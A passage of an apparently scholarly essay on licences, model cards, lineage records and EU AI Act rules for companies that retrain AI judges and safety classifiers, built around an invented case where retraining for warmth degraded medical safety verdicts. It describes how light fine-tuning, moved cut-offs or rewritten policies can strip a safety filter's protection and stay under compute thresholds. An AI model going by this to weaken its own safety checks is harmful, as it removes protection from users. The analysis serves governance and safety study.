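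Another objection concerns OpenMDW's statement that users are "solely responsible" for any due diligence on the model. The lawyer Pamela Chestek argued that a court could interpret this as a duty. If so, the companion company might have broken the licence by retraining J without first investigating it. Dolan replied that the wording only allocates risk, and pointed to similar wording in Apache 2.0. Dolan's interpretation seems better, because the alternative would oblige every user to investigate a model before doing anything with it. A company would therefore not lose its licence for failing to test its judge.

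### Whether retraining weakens a guardrail

Suppose the laboratory had released J under NVIDIA's October 2025 terms. The company would lose its rights if it acted to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail in the model. Whether retraining J for warmth does this depends on what counts as a guardrail, which no court seems to have decided.

The company could argue for a narrow meaning of "guardrail". NVIDIA lists guardrails alongside encryption, authentication and digital rights management, which are all mechanisms that stop someone from doing something. J contains no such mechanism, since separate software does the blocking. The same licence allows users to create modified models. If every change to what a judge rewards weakened a guardrail, this permission would be of very little use for judges.

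The laboratory could answer that the licence's definition of the model includes its weights, and that J's preference for safe answers is in the weights. The clause also covers any "safety guardrail hyperparameter", which fairly describes a filter's cut-off. It does not mention intent, so it may not matter that the company meant to change only the tone. The loss of efficacy is not hard to show, since J2 did far worse than J in the invented medical test.

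The laboratory's argument seems stronger for J, because the laboratory published J with a cut-off for unsafe replies and so offered it as a safety filter. The company's argument would be stronger for a judge that scored only style or general helpfulness. Courts also often resolve ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract, which would help the company.

Even if J is a guardrail, the company keeps its rights if it has a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The company could claim that J2 meets this description. That claim is plausible for affectionate replies, since a companion chatbot has good reason to allow some replies that J would score low. It is much less plausible for medical advice, where the company's customers need at least as much protection as J gave. The company could probably have met the condition by having the original J check every reply about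 health.

The Nemotron 3 Ultra judge accepts principles that the user writes, so supplying new ones is ordinary use and would be hard to call circumvention, even if the clause applied to that judge. Moving a safety classifier from a strict setting to a loose one looks more like reducing a guardrail's efficacy, although the original provider offered both settings.

Ending the licence could also leave the chatbot running without a filter. The company would lose its rights to both J and J2, so it could not lawfully restore the original filter. But it could argue that it may keep offering the chatbot it trained on J2's scores, because those scores are outputs, which the licence excludes from its definition of a modified model. A better clause would give the modifier a deadline to restore the lost protection and require it to suspend the affected product until it does.

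### Passing on a retrained judge

Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes modified files to include prominent notices in them stating that they changed the files. Dolan confirms that OpenMDW-1.1 does not require this. The difference would matter if the companion company published J2 for others to use.

Under OpenMDW, the company would have to keep the laboratory's notices of origin but would not have to add its own. A developer who downloaded J2 could find the laboratory's name and documentation but nothing about the 20,000 comparisons that favoured warmth. If that developer's product then hurt someone, an investigator might attribute J2's medical verdicts to the laboratory. NVIDIA's licences require a notice that NVIDIA licensed the model in some cases, but they likewise allow modifiers to add their own copyright statement without requiring it.

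With Apache's notice, the next developer would at least know to ask what had changed. But the notice need not describe the change, and "modified by the companion company" would not reveal that J2 had become worse at medical advice. Some modifiers could also argue that the duty does not apply to them. A modifier can publish an adapter instead of a full set of new weights. An adapter is a small file of changes that software combines with the original judge when it runs. The original files stay unchanged, so there is arguably no modified file to mark. The definitions of derivative works in Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement also exclude works that "remain separable from" the original, and this exclusion might cover an adapter.

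In the running case, the duty to mark changes would not apply, because the company ran J2 on its own computers and gave customers access to a chatbot, which isn't the same as distributing J2. Apache 2.0 would have let the company keep the retraining secret. To require disclosure, the laboratory would need a condition that applied to use as well as distribution.

NVIDIA has written such a condition, though for a different purpose. Under the October 2025 licence, anyone who used a Cosmos model or its outputs to train another AI model had to put "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a related website, user interface or document. A similar term for J would have required the company to disclose its use of J even though customers never received a copy. The disclosure would also need to mention any modifications, because "Built on J" alone would make the chatbot sound safer than it was.

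The company's advertisement, "97% of replies rated safe by J", raises a separate problem with the name. NVIDIA's licences allow people to use its names and trademarks for little more than describing where a model came from, and OpenMDW does not mention trademark rights among those it grants. The company could truthfully say that it built J2 from J, but it had no permission to present J2's verdicts as J's. If "J" is a trademark, the laboratory could probably object under trademark law. Some software projects require new names for modified versions for the same legal reason. The laboratory's claim might not depend on the licence, since the advertisement was misleading whatever the terms for modifying J.

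### Guard models and stacked licences

Licences for other developers' safety classifiers range from almost unrestricted to tightly restrictive. The Qwen Team released Qwen3Guard under Apache 2.0, so anyone may retrain it to allow more content, but they must mark the files they changed if they distribute the modified version.

Google released ShieldGemma, its family of safety classifiers, under the Gemma Terms of Use. Those terms also require notices on modified files. In addition, they ban certain uses and require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass those bans on to the next user. This gives Google more control than Apache 2.0 does, but a list of banned uses is of limited help against a careless modifier, because a companion chatbot doesn't become a banned use merely because its maker retrained the judge badly.

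Meta released Llama Guard 4 under the Llama 4 Community License, which includes an acceptable use policy and an indemnity. Under the licence, anyone who uses the model or its outputs to improve another AI model, and then makes that model available, must begin its name with "Llama". If J had been a version of Llama Guard, this requirement could have applied to the chatbot as well as J2, and the name might have given the woman's family a clue to the chatbot's origins. The Llama licences also end if users bring certain intellectual property claims, which Dolan notes include counterclaims and claims about a model's outputs as well as its weights.

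A judge may have several licences, because each firm that helped build it can set terms for its own contribution. NVIDIA, for example, could add its own licence to its Llama-based judge but could not release users from Meta's, which is presumably why the judge's name starts with "Llama". Anyone who modifies that judge must comply with both licences, following the stricter terms where they overlap. In the running case, a permissive licence from the laboratory would not help the company if the maker of J's base model had banned the way the company used J2.

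Dolan and Chestek discussed what happens when someone breaks only one of the licences. Dolan agrees that in ordinary software, the user loses the part that the licence covers and keeps the components that others licensed separately. This works because software components are usually in separate files. Retraining adjusts the same weights that the base model's maker and the laboratory had already set, so nobody can remove the laboratory's contribution from J2 and keep the rest. If the company loses one of the licences, it in practice loses the whole judge.

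### Who can enforce a licence

The laboratory can enforce J's licence, and the base model's maker can enforce its own. The woman's family almost certainly can't enforce either, because US law usually lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit that person, and none of these licences gives users of the finished product any rights. A guardrail clause might have been written to protect people like her, but only the laboratory could decide whether to enforce it, and it would first have to learn that J2 existed.

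The laboratory could sue for breach of contract or for copyright infringement. A contract claim would probably bring in little money, because the laboratory gave J away and may have lost nothing it can measure. A copyright claim offers a more useful remedy, a court order to stop using the judge. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court considered model-railway software whose licence required modifiers to describe their changes. The court held that someone who ignores such a condition can be liable for copyright infringement, even though the software was free.

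NVIDIA's October 2025 licence text makes its permission "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, and OpenMDW gives permission "subject to your compliance". Both phrases help a provider argue that a user who breaks the terms is copying without permission.

All of this assumes that copyright protects a judge's weights, which is uncertain. In the United States, copyright covers original work by human authors. People chose J's training data and design, but an automatic procedure set the weights. A court might see the weights as the product of those human choices, or as the output of a calculation that nobody authored. European law gives some databases separate protection, though it isn't clear that a set of weights qualifies. OpenMDW deals with the uncertainty by granting permission under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights exist.

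If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence may still bind the company as a contract. Under NVIDIA's terms, using a model counts as accepting them, although courts generally look for evidence that the user had a fair chance to see the terms. The contract would not bind a stranger who got a copy of J2 from someone else and never saw the laboratory's terms, so it is a poor way to control a judge that has been passed on several times.

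NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement defines a derivative work as one whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship". If retraining by an automatic procedure doesn't meet that standard, J2 is not a derivative work under the agreement, and the duties attached to derivative works may not apply to it. The indemnity would probably still apply, since it also covers claims related to the use of the original model.

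### Disclaimers and indemnities after an injury

All of these licences provide the model "as is", with no promise that it works or suits any purpose. OpenMDW's disclaimer covers even defects that nobody could have discovered. These terms make it hard for the companion company to recover its losses from the laboratory, although NVIDIA's texts allow for the possibility that the law bars a provider from excluding liability for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

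The disclaimers do not bind the injured woman, because she never agreed to J's licence and two firms can't contract away a third person's right to sue. NVIDIA's limit on damages covers only liability "to You", the licensee. OpenMDW excludes liability for "any claim", but this broader wording does not make her a party to the agreement. In the EU, product liability law also prevents firms from excluding by contract their liability to an injured person. The chatbot's own terms of service, which she probably did accept, may also contain a disclaimer, but those terms are between her and the company.

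An indemnity affects who finally pays. Suppose a US court awards the woman $1 million and orders the laboratory to pay $200,000 of it. Under an indemnity like NVIDIA's, the laboratory could ask the company to repay the $200,000 and the laboratory's legal costs. Under OpenMDW or Apache 2.0, the laboratory would usually have to pay its share itself, unless another agreement or rule of law let it recover the money.

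Even NVIDIA's indemnity might not cover the $200,000. Delaware law governs NVIDIA's licences, and Delaware courts require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence. The indemnity covers "any claim" related to the user's use of the model but doesn't mention NVIDIA's negligence. If the court had ordered the laboratory to pay because it failed to test or warn, the company could argue that the indemnity doesn't apply. The laboratory would have a better case if it had to pay without being at fault, or if it spent money defending a claim that failed.

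The indemnity is also worth only what the company can pay. A small chatbot firm facing a serious injury claim may have no money left after paying the woman, or may go bankrupt before she wins. For real protection, a laboratory would have to require insurance, which none of these licences does. It would also need to know who had downloaded J to check that they were insured.

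## Model cards and records of lineage

J's licence governs what the companion company may do with J. The company could have learned about J mainly from J's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model to its users.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Each card would be a one- or two-page record of who built the model, its version, its intended use, the data its developers used, and how well it works for different groups of people. They also asked for any decision threshold (for J, the recommended cut-off) and a list of out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. They hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

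A card helps an investigator by showing what a modifier could have known. If the laboratory warned on J's card that even light retraining can spoil its medical verdicts, the company could hardly claim surprise when that happened. If the laboratory knew of the problem and left it off the card, the omission might support a failure-to-warn claim in the United States. Developers can edit a card at any time, so the investigator needs the version that was posted when the company downloaded J. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, keeps earlier versions.

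### NVIDIA's card for a generative judge

In its model card for Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, NVIDIA (2025) states in one sentence that the model is intended to score a chatbot's response against a principle the user has written. The card lists no out-of-scope uses.

The score reflects both the principle supplied by whoever runs the judge and the preferences in its training data, HelpSteer3. That dataset contains 77,564 responses, each with up to three written comments on its helpfulness. NVIDIA gives the labelling method as "Human", but the card doesn't identify the commenters or describe their instructions, so a company building on the judge would have to look elsewhere to learn whose idea of helpfulness it reflects.

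NVIDIA reports that the judge scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench, which also covers chat and safety, and did much better on safety (95.5) than on chat (80.4). The card has no separate result for medical advice.

According to the card's description of the input format, the judge accepts up to 128,000 tokens of conversation, but NVIDIA trained it only on conversations of up to 8,000. This matters for a companion chatbot because someone who talks to it every evening for months will soon exceed 8,000 tokens. The main card has no limitations section, where a reader might expect to find this, though it refers to separate subcards on bias, safety and privacy.

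### OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI documents gpt-oss-safeguard in a short card and a longer technical report. It built the model in two sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, each from the gpt-oss model of the same size. On the card, OpenAI calls the model's ability to apply any written policy "bring your own policy". It suggests using the model to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs or to label online content, and recommends the original gpt-oss models for other uses.

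OpenAI states in the report that well-trained dedicated classifiers can still outperform the model, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI handles the speed and expense in its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by using smaller classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It sometimes also lets Safety Reasoner finish its check after the user has received a reply.

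The report compares the judge with other OpenAI models on three tests:

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (parent of the larger judge) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

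The figures in the first column look low because the test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every one right. With five policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right a little under half the time. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.)

An investigator should also be cautious about relying on the judge's written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why the judge approved a harmful reply. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content, even language that doesn't reflect the policy the user supplied.

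Neither company's documentation includes advice to rerun tests after retraining. The header of NVIDIA's card contains an unexplained setting, "fine-tuning: false", which probably controls a website feature, since the licence allows modification. NVIDIA came closer in its card for the judge behind Nemotron 3 Super, where it advises that building "foundation and fine-tuned models" into a product requires extra testing on data from the intended use. But that card gives no test scores, so a modifier would have no published figures to compare with.

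### What stops being true after retraining

The gap in OpenAI's advice is odd, because most of its report compares a model before and after retraining. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by retraining gpt-oss to apply written policies, then tested both models as chatbots in case someone used the judge that way. In difficult conversations about self-harm intent, the larger version's share of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 13.6% after retraining. On a test of social stereotypes, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 87% to 93%. OpenAI describes the two models as generally on a par, with minor declines in some categories, but gpt-oss's self-harm and bias results would both have been wrong on the new model's card.

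Retraining can also damage a judge much more than this. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless general-purpose examples. One of them went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. However, the test had only 20 prompts, and the training data had nothing to do with classifying text.

For the running case, the statements on J's card would fare as follows:

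| Statement about J | Does it hold for J2? |
|---|---|
| Design, size and base model | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, but it leaves out the 20,000 new comparisons |
| Intended use | Only as a record of what the laboratory built J for |
| Test scores and bias findings | Unknown until someone reruns the tests |
| Recommended cut-off | Unknown, because retraining can shift every score |
| Known limitations | Probably, though retraining may worsen or cure them |

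The same goes for the real cards. Retraining gpt-oss-safeguard would leave it just as slow, so that limitation would still apply, but the 46.3% figure would not. Even the "bring your own policy" claim could become false, because a company that retrained the model on thousands of examples labelled under one policy might end up with a judge that applies that policy whatever the user supplies.

A card can warn about this in a few lines. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft template with a notice for anyone who modifies the model. Under the notice, the safety properties on the card apply only to that release, and modifiers must update or replace the card with new evaluations. The notice also recommends at least a spot check of key safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. Another part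 of the template covers whether the developer tested the model on medical harm and whether the model refers users to medical professionals. If the laboratory had used this template, the companion company would have had clear notice of the test it skipped.

### How Hugging Face records a model's parents

If the company had published J2 on Hugging Face, it could have named J as the parent in the "base_model" field, which is described in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide. The site then shows the parent on the new model's page and labels the relationship as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized (compressed) copy. Another field, "new_version", adds a link from the old model's page to a newer version. The laboratory could use it to direct people from J to a corrected version, but a company that had already downloaded J would see the link only if it returned to J's page.

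The system relies on uploaders to be honest and thorough. People can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that nobody verifies the parent field and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent.

Even a card that names a parent may name the wrong one. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that cards often named the original base model instead of the direct parent. It estimated from a manual check of 500 cards that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. If J2's card did this, it would credit the maker of J's base model and leave out the laboratory. A card's text can sometimes fill a gap in the field. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple search of card text for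 model names found the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models.

Investigators can also compare the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a small part of each model's weights and measures how closely they match. In a small test that paired 15 published models with 8 possible parents, the tool identified the parent in all 13 true cases and found no false matches in the other 107 pairings. It can't always distinguish between two closely related candidates, so it might not show whether J2 came from J or directly from J's base model. It also requires access to J2's weights, which the company never published.

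The chatbot is harder to trace than J2. It learned from J2's scores but contains none of J2's weights, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection. Hugging Face also has no label for "trained on this judge's scores", and the chatbot's parent field would list the language model it started from, not J2. Chae and colleagues call this problem "hidden heritage" and use their template to ask developers to name any model that scored outputs during training. A judge's own card can also record the link, as NVIDIA's does by listing Nemotron 3 Super as the model its judge helped train, but a provider can record only the training it knows about.

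### How cards and licences change from parent to child

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced the families that their uploaders had declared. About 67% of all models had a card, and models with declared relatives almost always did. But the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which seems to come from fine-tuning software. Such software can record training settings accurately but can't explain why someone wanted the model to behave differently.

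A retrained model's card can be shorter than its parent's without being worse, since it can link to the parent's card for details that haven't changed. For a retrained judge, though, the missing information is likely to be what matters most, because the parent's card can't describe the judge's new values and the parent's test results no longer apply.

Licences also change between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues found that the child had a different licence in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs (about 48,000). Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When the parent was under Google's Gemma terms and the child's licence differed, the child's was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google requires modifiers to pass on its bans on certain uses, and neither of these licences includes them. Some of these modifiers had probably broken the parent's licence, and anyone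 who relied on the child's card would not know about the bans.

Licence restrictions can also disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models and on to about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a project, the project dropped restrictive terms in favour of a permissive licence. Of the links that began with a specialised AI licence, only 0.4% ended in a project with that type of licence. Jewitt and colleagues treat this as widespread non-compliance, which may be too harsh. A project's own code can lawfully have a different licence from the model it uses, and a project that only has users' computers download the model may not be distributing it. Still, someone who checks only the project's licence could easily miss the restrictions on the judge it uses.

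### A minimum record of changes

A modifier could fill most of these gaps with a short record of what it changed. The record should identify the parent by its hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A name isn't enough, because the laboratory may release several versions of J under the same one. The record should also state where the new training data came from, who chose the values, which verdicts flipped on a fixed set of test pairs, and which of the parent's tests the modifier reran. With invented hashes and the counts from the earlier attribution test, the record for J2 would be:

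| Entry | Record for J2 |
|---|---|
| Parent | J, hash 4e1a… |
| New model | J2, hash c07b… |
| Data source | 20,000 comparisons of companion-chat replies, made by the company's raters |
| Who chose the values | The company's product team, which asked raters to prefer the warmer reply, the one more likely to keep the conversation going |
| Verdicts that flipped | Of 1,000 medical pairs, 200 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right |
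| Tests rerun | The medical pairs only. The company did not rerun J's other tests or recheck the cut-off |

The entry on values names the product team because the raters were following the team's instructions. "Labelled by humans" would be true of both J and J2, so it would not show the main difference between them.

The record includes the number of flipped verdicts because an overall score can hide them. J was right on 92% of the medical pairs and J2 on 74%. If medical pairs made up 2% of a general test, this 18-point drop would lower the overall score by only 0.36 points, and a small improvement on everyday chat would cancel it. Both judges must be tested on the same pairs, and the modifier must not train on them. The laboratory could publish some pairs for modifiers to use and withhold others, so that an outside tester could check whether a modifier had trained on the published ones.

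A small test is enough to catch a failure this serious. In a random sample of 50 of the medical pairs, about 10 verdicts would have changed from right to wrong. The company ran no such test, so an honest record at launch would have had "not tested" in the last two rows. That entry would still have shown an employee reviewing the launch that nobody had checked J2's medical verdicts, and the company could not later have claimed otherwise.

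### Whether unverified cards are worth having

Critics can fairly object that developers write their own cards and that nobody checks them. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded sentiment-classification models on Hugging Face. It reports that about 88% of authors overstated their model's performance, and that 96% of the cards had no information on bias, risks and limitations. Chae and colleagues found safety-related content for 75% of the 500 most downloaded models of all kinds, but they searched for keywords, including terms as general as "capabilities" and "environment", so many of those cards may contain no real warning.

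Some entries can be verified. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a "verified" badge for test results that a developer produced on Hugging Face's own computing service with approved software. The badge makes it harder to invent a score, but a developer can still choose only flattering tests. The change record is easier to check than most cards, because anyone with both judges and the test pairs can recount the flipped verdicts. J2 was private, though, so an outsider would have needed the company's cooperation or a court order.

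The evidence on whether people read cards is indirect. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that models with better documentation tend to be more popular. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that weekly downloads rose moderately after detailed cards were added to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Chae and colleagues, however, found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how much its card covers safety and governance. Users may mostly value the parts that help them run a model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular cards and found sample code in 17 of them, but material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12. To make warnings harder to skip, Chae and colleagues suggest requiring people to acknowledge them before downloading.

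A card can support accountability even if nobody reads it. If J's card had warned about retraining, the company would have been careless not to read it, and ignorance would be a poor excuse. Even a false entry helps an investigator, because it ties a named firm to a specific, testable claim. But an honest change record can become evidence against the firm that wrote it. A company that found 200 new medical failures and launched J2 anyway would have a strong reason not to record them, so voluntary records will probably be least complete in the cases that matter most.

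## When EU law treats the modifier as a new provider

Modifiers have the least reason to keep voluntary records when those records would contain bad news, so it matters whether the law requires them. The EU's AI Act requires records, and in some cases tests, but mostly from the "provider", the firm that develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A modifier can become a provider under the Act's rules for general-purpose models or under its rules for AI systems classed as high-risk. The company that retrained J would probably not become a provider under either set of rules.

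### The one-third test

The AI Act doesn't specify when changing a general-purpose model makes someone its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger posed by the most capable models).

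The Commission uses the computing power needed for a modification as an indicator of whether the change is significant. Computing power is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a computer does during training. A modification normally counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the FLOP used to train the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

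The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so civil liability for a modified product follows separate rules.

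### Whether a judge is a general-purpose model

The one-third test applies only if the judge is a general-purpose model, which the Act defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

J was built from a large language model, so it may well pass the first part of this test. It fails the second because it returns only a number and its only task is scoring replies. The Commission gives the example of a chess model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not general-purpose because it generates none of the outputs listed in the test and performs only a narrow set of tasks. J seems to be in much the same legal position, even though most of its weights come from a model that could write essays.

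A generative judge produces language, so the presumption applies if its training was large enough. The judge's maker could still argue that the judge is too narrow, as the Commission accepts for a model that only transcribes speech. This argument is plausible for a classifier that writes only "safe" or "unsafe". It is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI retrained to apply written policies and was still able to test as an ordinary chatbot. Two judges that give the same verdict on the same reply could therefore have different legal status because one also writes out its reasons.

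The laboratory is a modifier too, since it built J on another firm's base model. Even if J were generative, the laboratory would probably have used far less than a third of the base model's training compute. The base model's maker might then be the only firm with the duties of a general-purpose model provider, though it had no part in choosing J's values or J2's.

### The compute needed to change J's values

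To see how far the company is from the threshold, suppose J is a generative judge that counts as general-purpose. Suppose also that its base model has 235 billion weights, with 22 billion active for each token, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The company's 20,000 comparisons contain two conversations each, which comes to 40 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per conversation.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token:

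| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| The company's retraining | 6 × 22 billion × 40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The laboratory's own training of J would add too little to change these figures. The retraining falls short of the threshold by a factor of 300,000. To reach it, the company would need 12 trillion tokens, or six billion comparisons. A smaller judge would need just as many, because the number of active weights appears in both calculations and cancels out. Even the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 6,000 times what the company used.

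Yet this retraining was enough to turn J's 1.5-point preference for the doctor reply into a half-point preference for the harmful one. A modifier can also change a judge's values without any training compute, by rewriting a generative judge's policy, moving the cut-off, or putting a minus sign in front of the score.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists as one drawback of compute thresholds that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while using far less compute than the threshold. A firm can also stop training just below the threshold. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge similarly report, from their clients' experience, that institutions have fine-tuned open models on fairly small datasets and quickly made a material difference to what the models can do.

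The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a modification that uses much less compute could still count as significant. But a change of values doesn't fit easily under generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The company could argue that J2 is as capable of scoring replies as J was and only gives higher scores to different ones. A regulator could answer that J2 gets 74% of medical pairs right where J got 92%, which looks like a lost capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* discourages this kind of argument, though, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances and identifies those circumstances with the one-third threshold.

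The company's chatbot is probably a general-purpose model, and if the company built it on someone else's model, the same test applies. The company would count the compute that directly updated the chatbot's weights. Training J2 did the most to change the chatbot's values, but the company would not count the compute used for it, because the European Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models and names reward models as an example.

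Under the guidelines, a firm that uses a general-purpose model only internally still places it on the market if the internal process is essential to a service the firm sells. J2's work as a live filter would probably qualify, so keeping J2 private is not what protects the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies against assuming that a model they never release is outside the Act.

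### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wanted to avoid treating most modifiers as new providers, and it acknowledges that few current modifications reach the threshold. It expects more to reach it as firms use more compute for modification. It set the threshold relative to the original model so that the rule treats modifiers of small and large models alike.

The threshold also makes more sense given a general-purpose provider's duties. If its model has no systemic risk, those duties are to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Adding 12 trillion tokens to a model raises serious questions about where the text came from that adding 40 million usually doesn't. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for duties about data, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour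 has changed.

These duties would have done little for the injured woman anyway. They would have required the company to record whatever tests it ran on J2, but not to run a medical one. The company would have given the documentation to other firms and, on request, to the authorities. Her family could have seen only the summary of training data. If the company had released J2 under a suitable open-source licence, the documentation duties would not have applied.

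However, a lower threshold would create less work for modifiers than they might expect, because the Commission limits their duties to the modification itself. The company would have had to document only the 20,000 comparisons, not the whole history of J, and a careful modifier would keep a similar record anyway.

Regulators could also look at behaviour directly. In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues consider comparing two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, alongside proxies such as compute and data. For J and J2, comparing answers would mean counting the medical pairs on which the verdict flipped, 220 out of 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much change makes a new model, and recommend experiments to find out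 how well the proxies track behaviour. Someone would also have to choose the questions, and a test of everyday chat could easily miss the change in J2.

So far the Commission has not replaced the one-third test. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a more recent Commission FAQ says that duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the result. Control would be a more promising criterion for the running case, since the company had complete control of J2. But it would not help with a scalar judge, which isn't a general-purpose model.

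### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk AI are much closer to what the woman needed. They require providers to manage risks, arrange human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it complies. These rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products or services, not to models as such.

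A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Medical devices are one example.

Under the current text of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

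- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider then loses that status for that system, but must help the new provider. Amendments in 2026 clarified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The first provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

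None of this applies to the companion company, because friendship and comfort are not among the listed purposes. The chatbot gave advice about medicine, but the company didn't sell it for that. If the chatbot had been marketed as a medical device, the company would have been its provider from the start, since it built the chatbot and sells it under its own name. In that case J2, as the filter, might also have counted as a safety component.

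Article 25 matters more when a firm changes somebody else's system. For example, a vendor might sell a hiring tool in which J scores applicants' written answers, and an employer that buys the tool might retrain J on its managers' preferences between pairs of answers. Because hiring is a listed purpose, the employer becomes the provider if its retraining is a substantial modification.

### When retraining is a substantial modification

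Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the two parts of the definition. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider had assessed. The employer's retraining would very likely qualify, regardless of how much compute it used, if it made the scores unfair to some group of applicants or less accurate.

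Smaller adjustments are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department uses a vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The department adds no data or code, but the system's risks may still change. Schnurr wants official guidance to describe the kinds of change that can matter, and suggests fine-tuning, training on new human feedback, revised instructions, replaced filters and altered safety thresholds. This list would cover many of the ways an AI judge can be modified.

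The vendor has some influence over who is responsible. If it assesses in advance how customers may retrain the judge, and within what limits, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification and the vendor remains the provider. If it defines the system narrowly, customers bear more of the responsibility. A customer could also make many small changes, each too minor to count as a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically review such changes together, though this would raise compliance costs.

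A modifier that becomes the provider needs a new conformity assessment, but under the EU's general guide to product rules, it doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the modification didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but retraining an AI judge can reverse verdicts that nobody meant to change, so the modifier can't be sure what is unaffected without testing.

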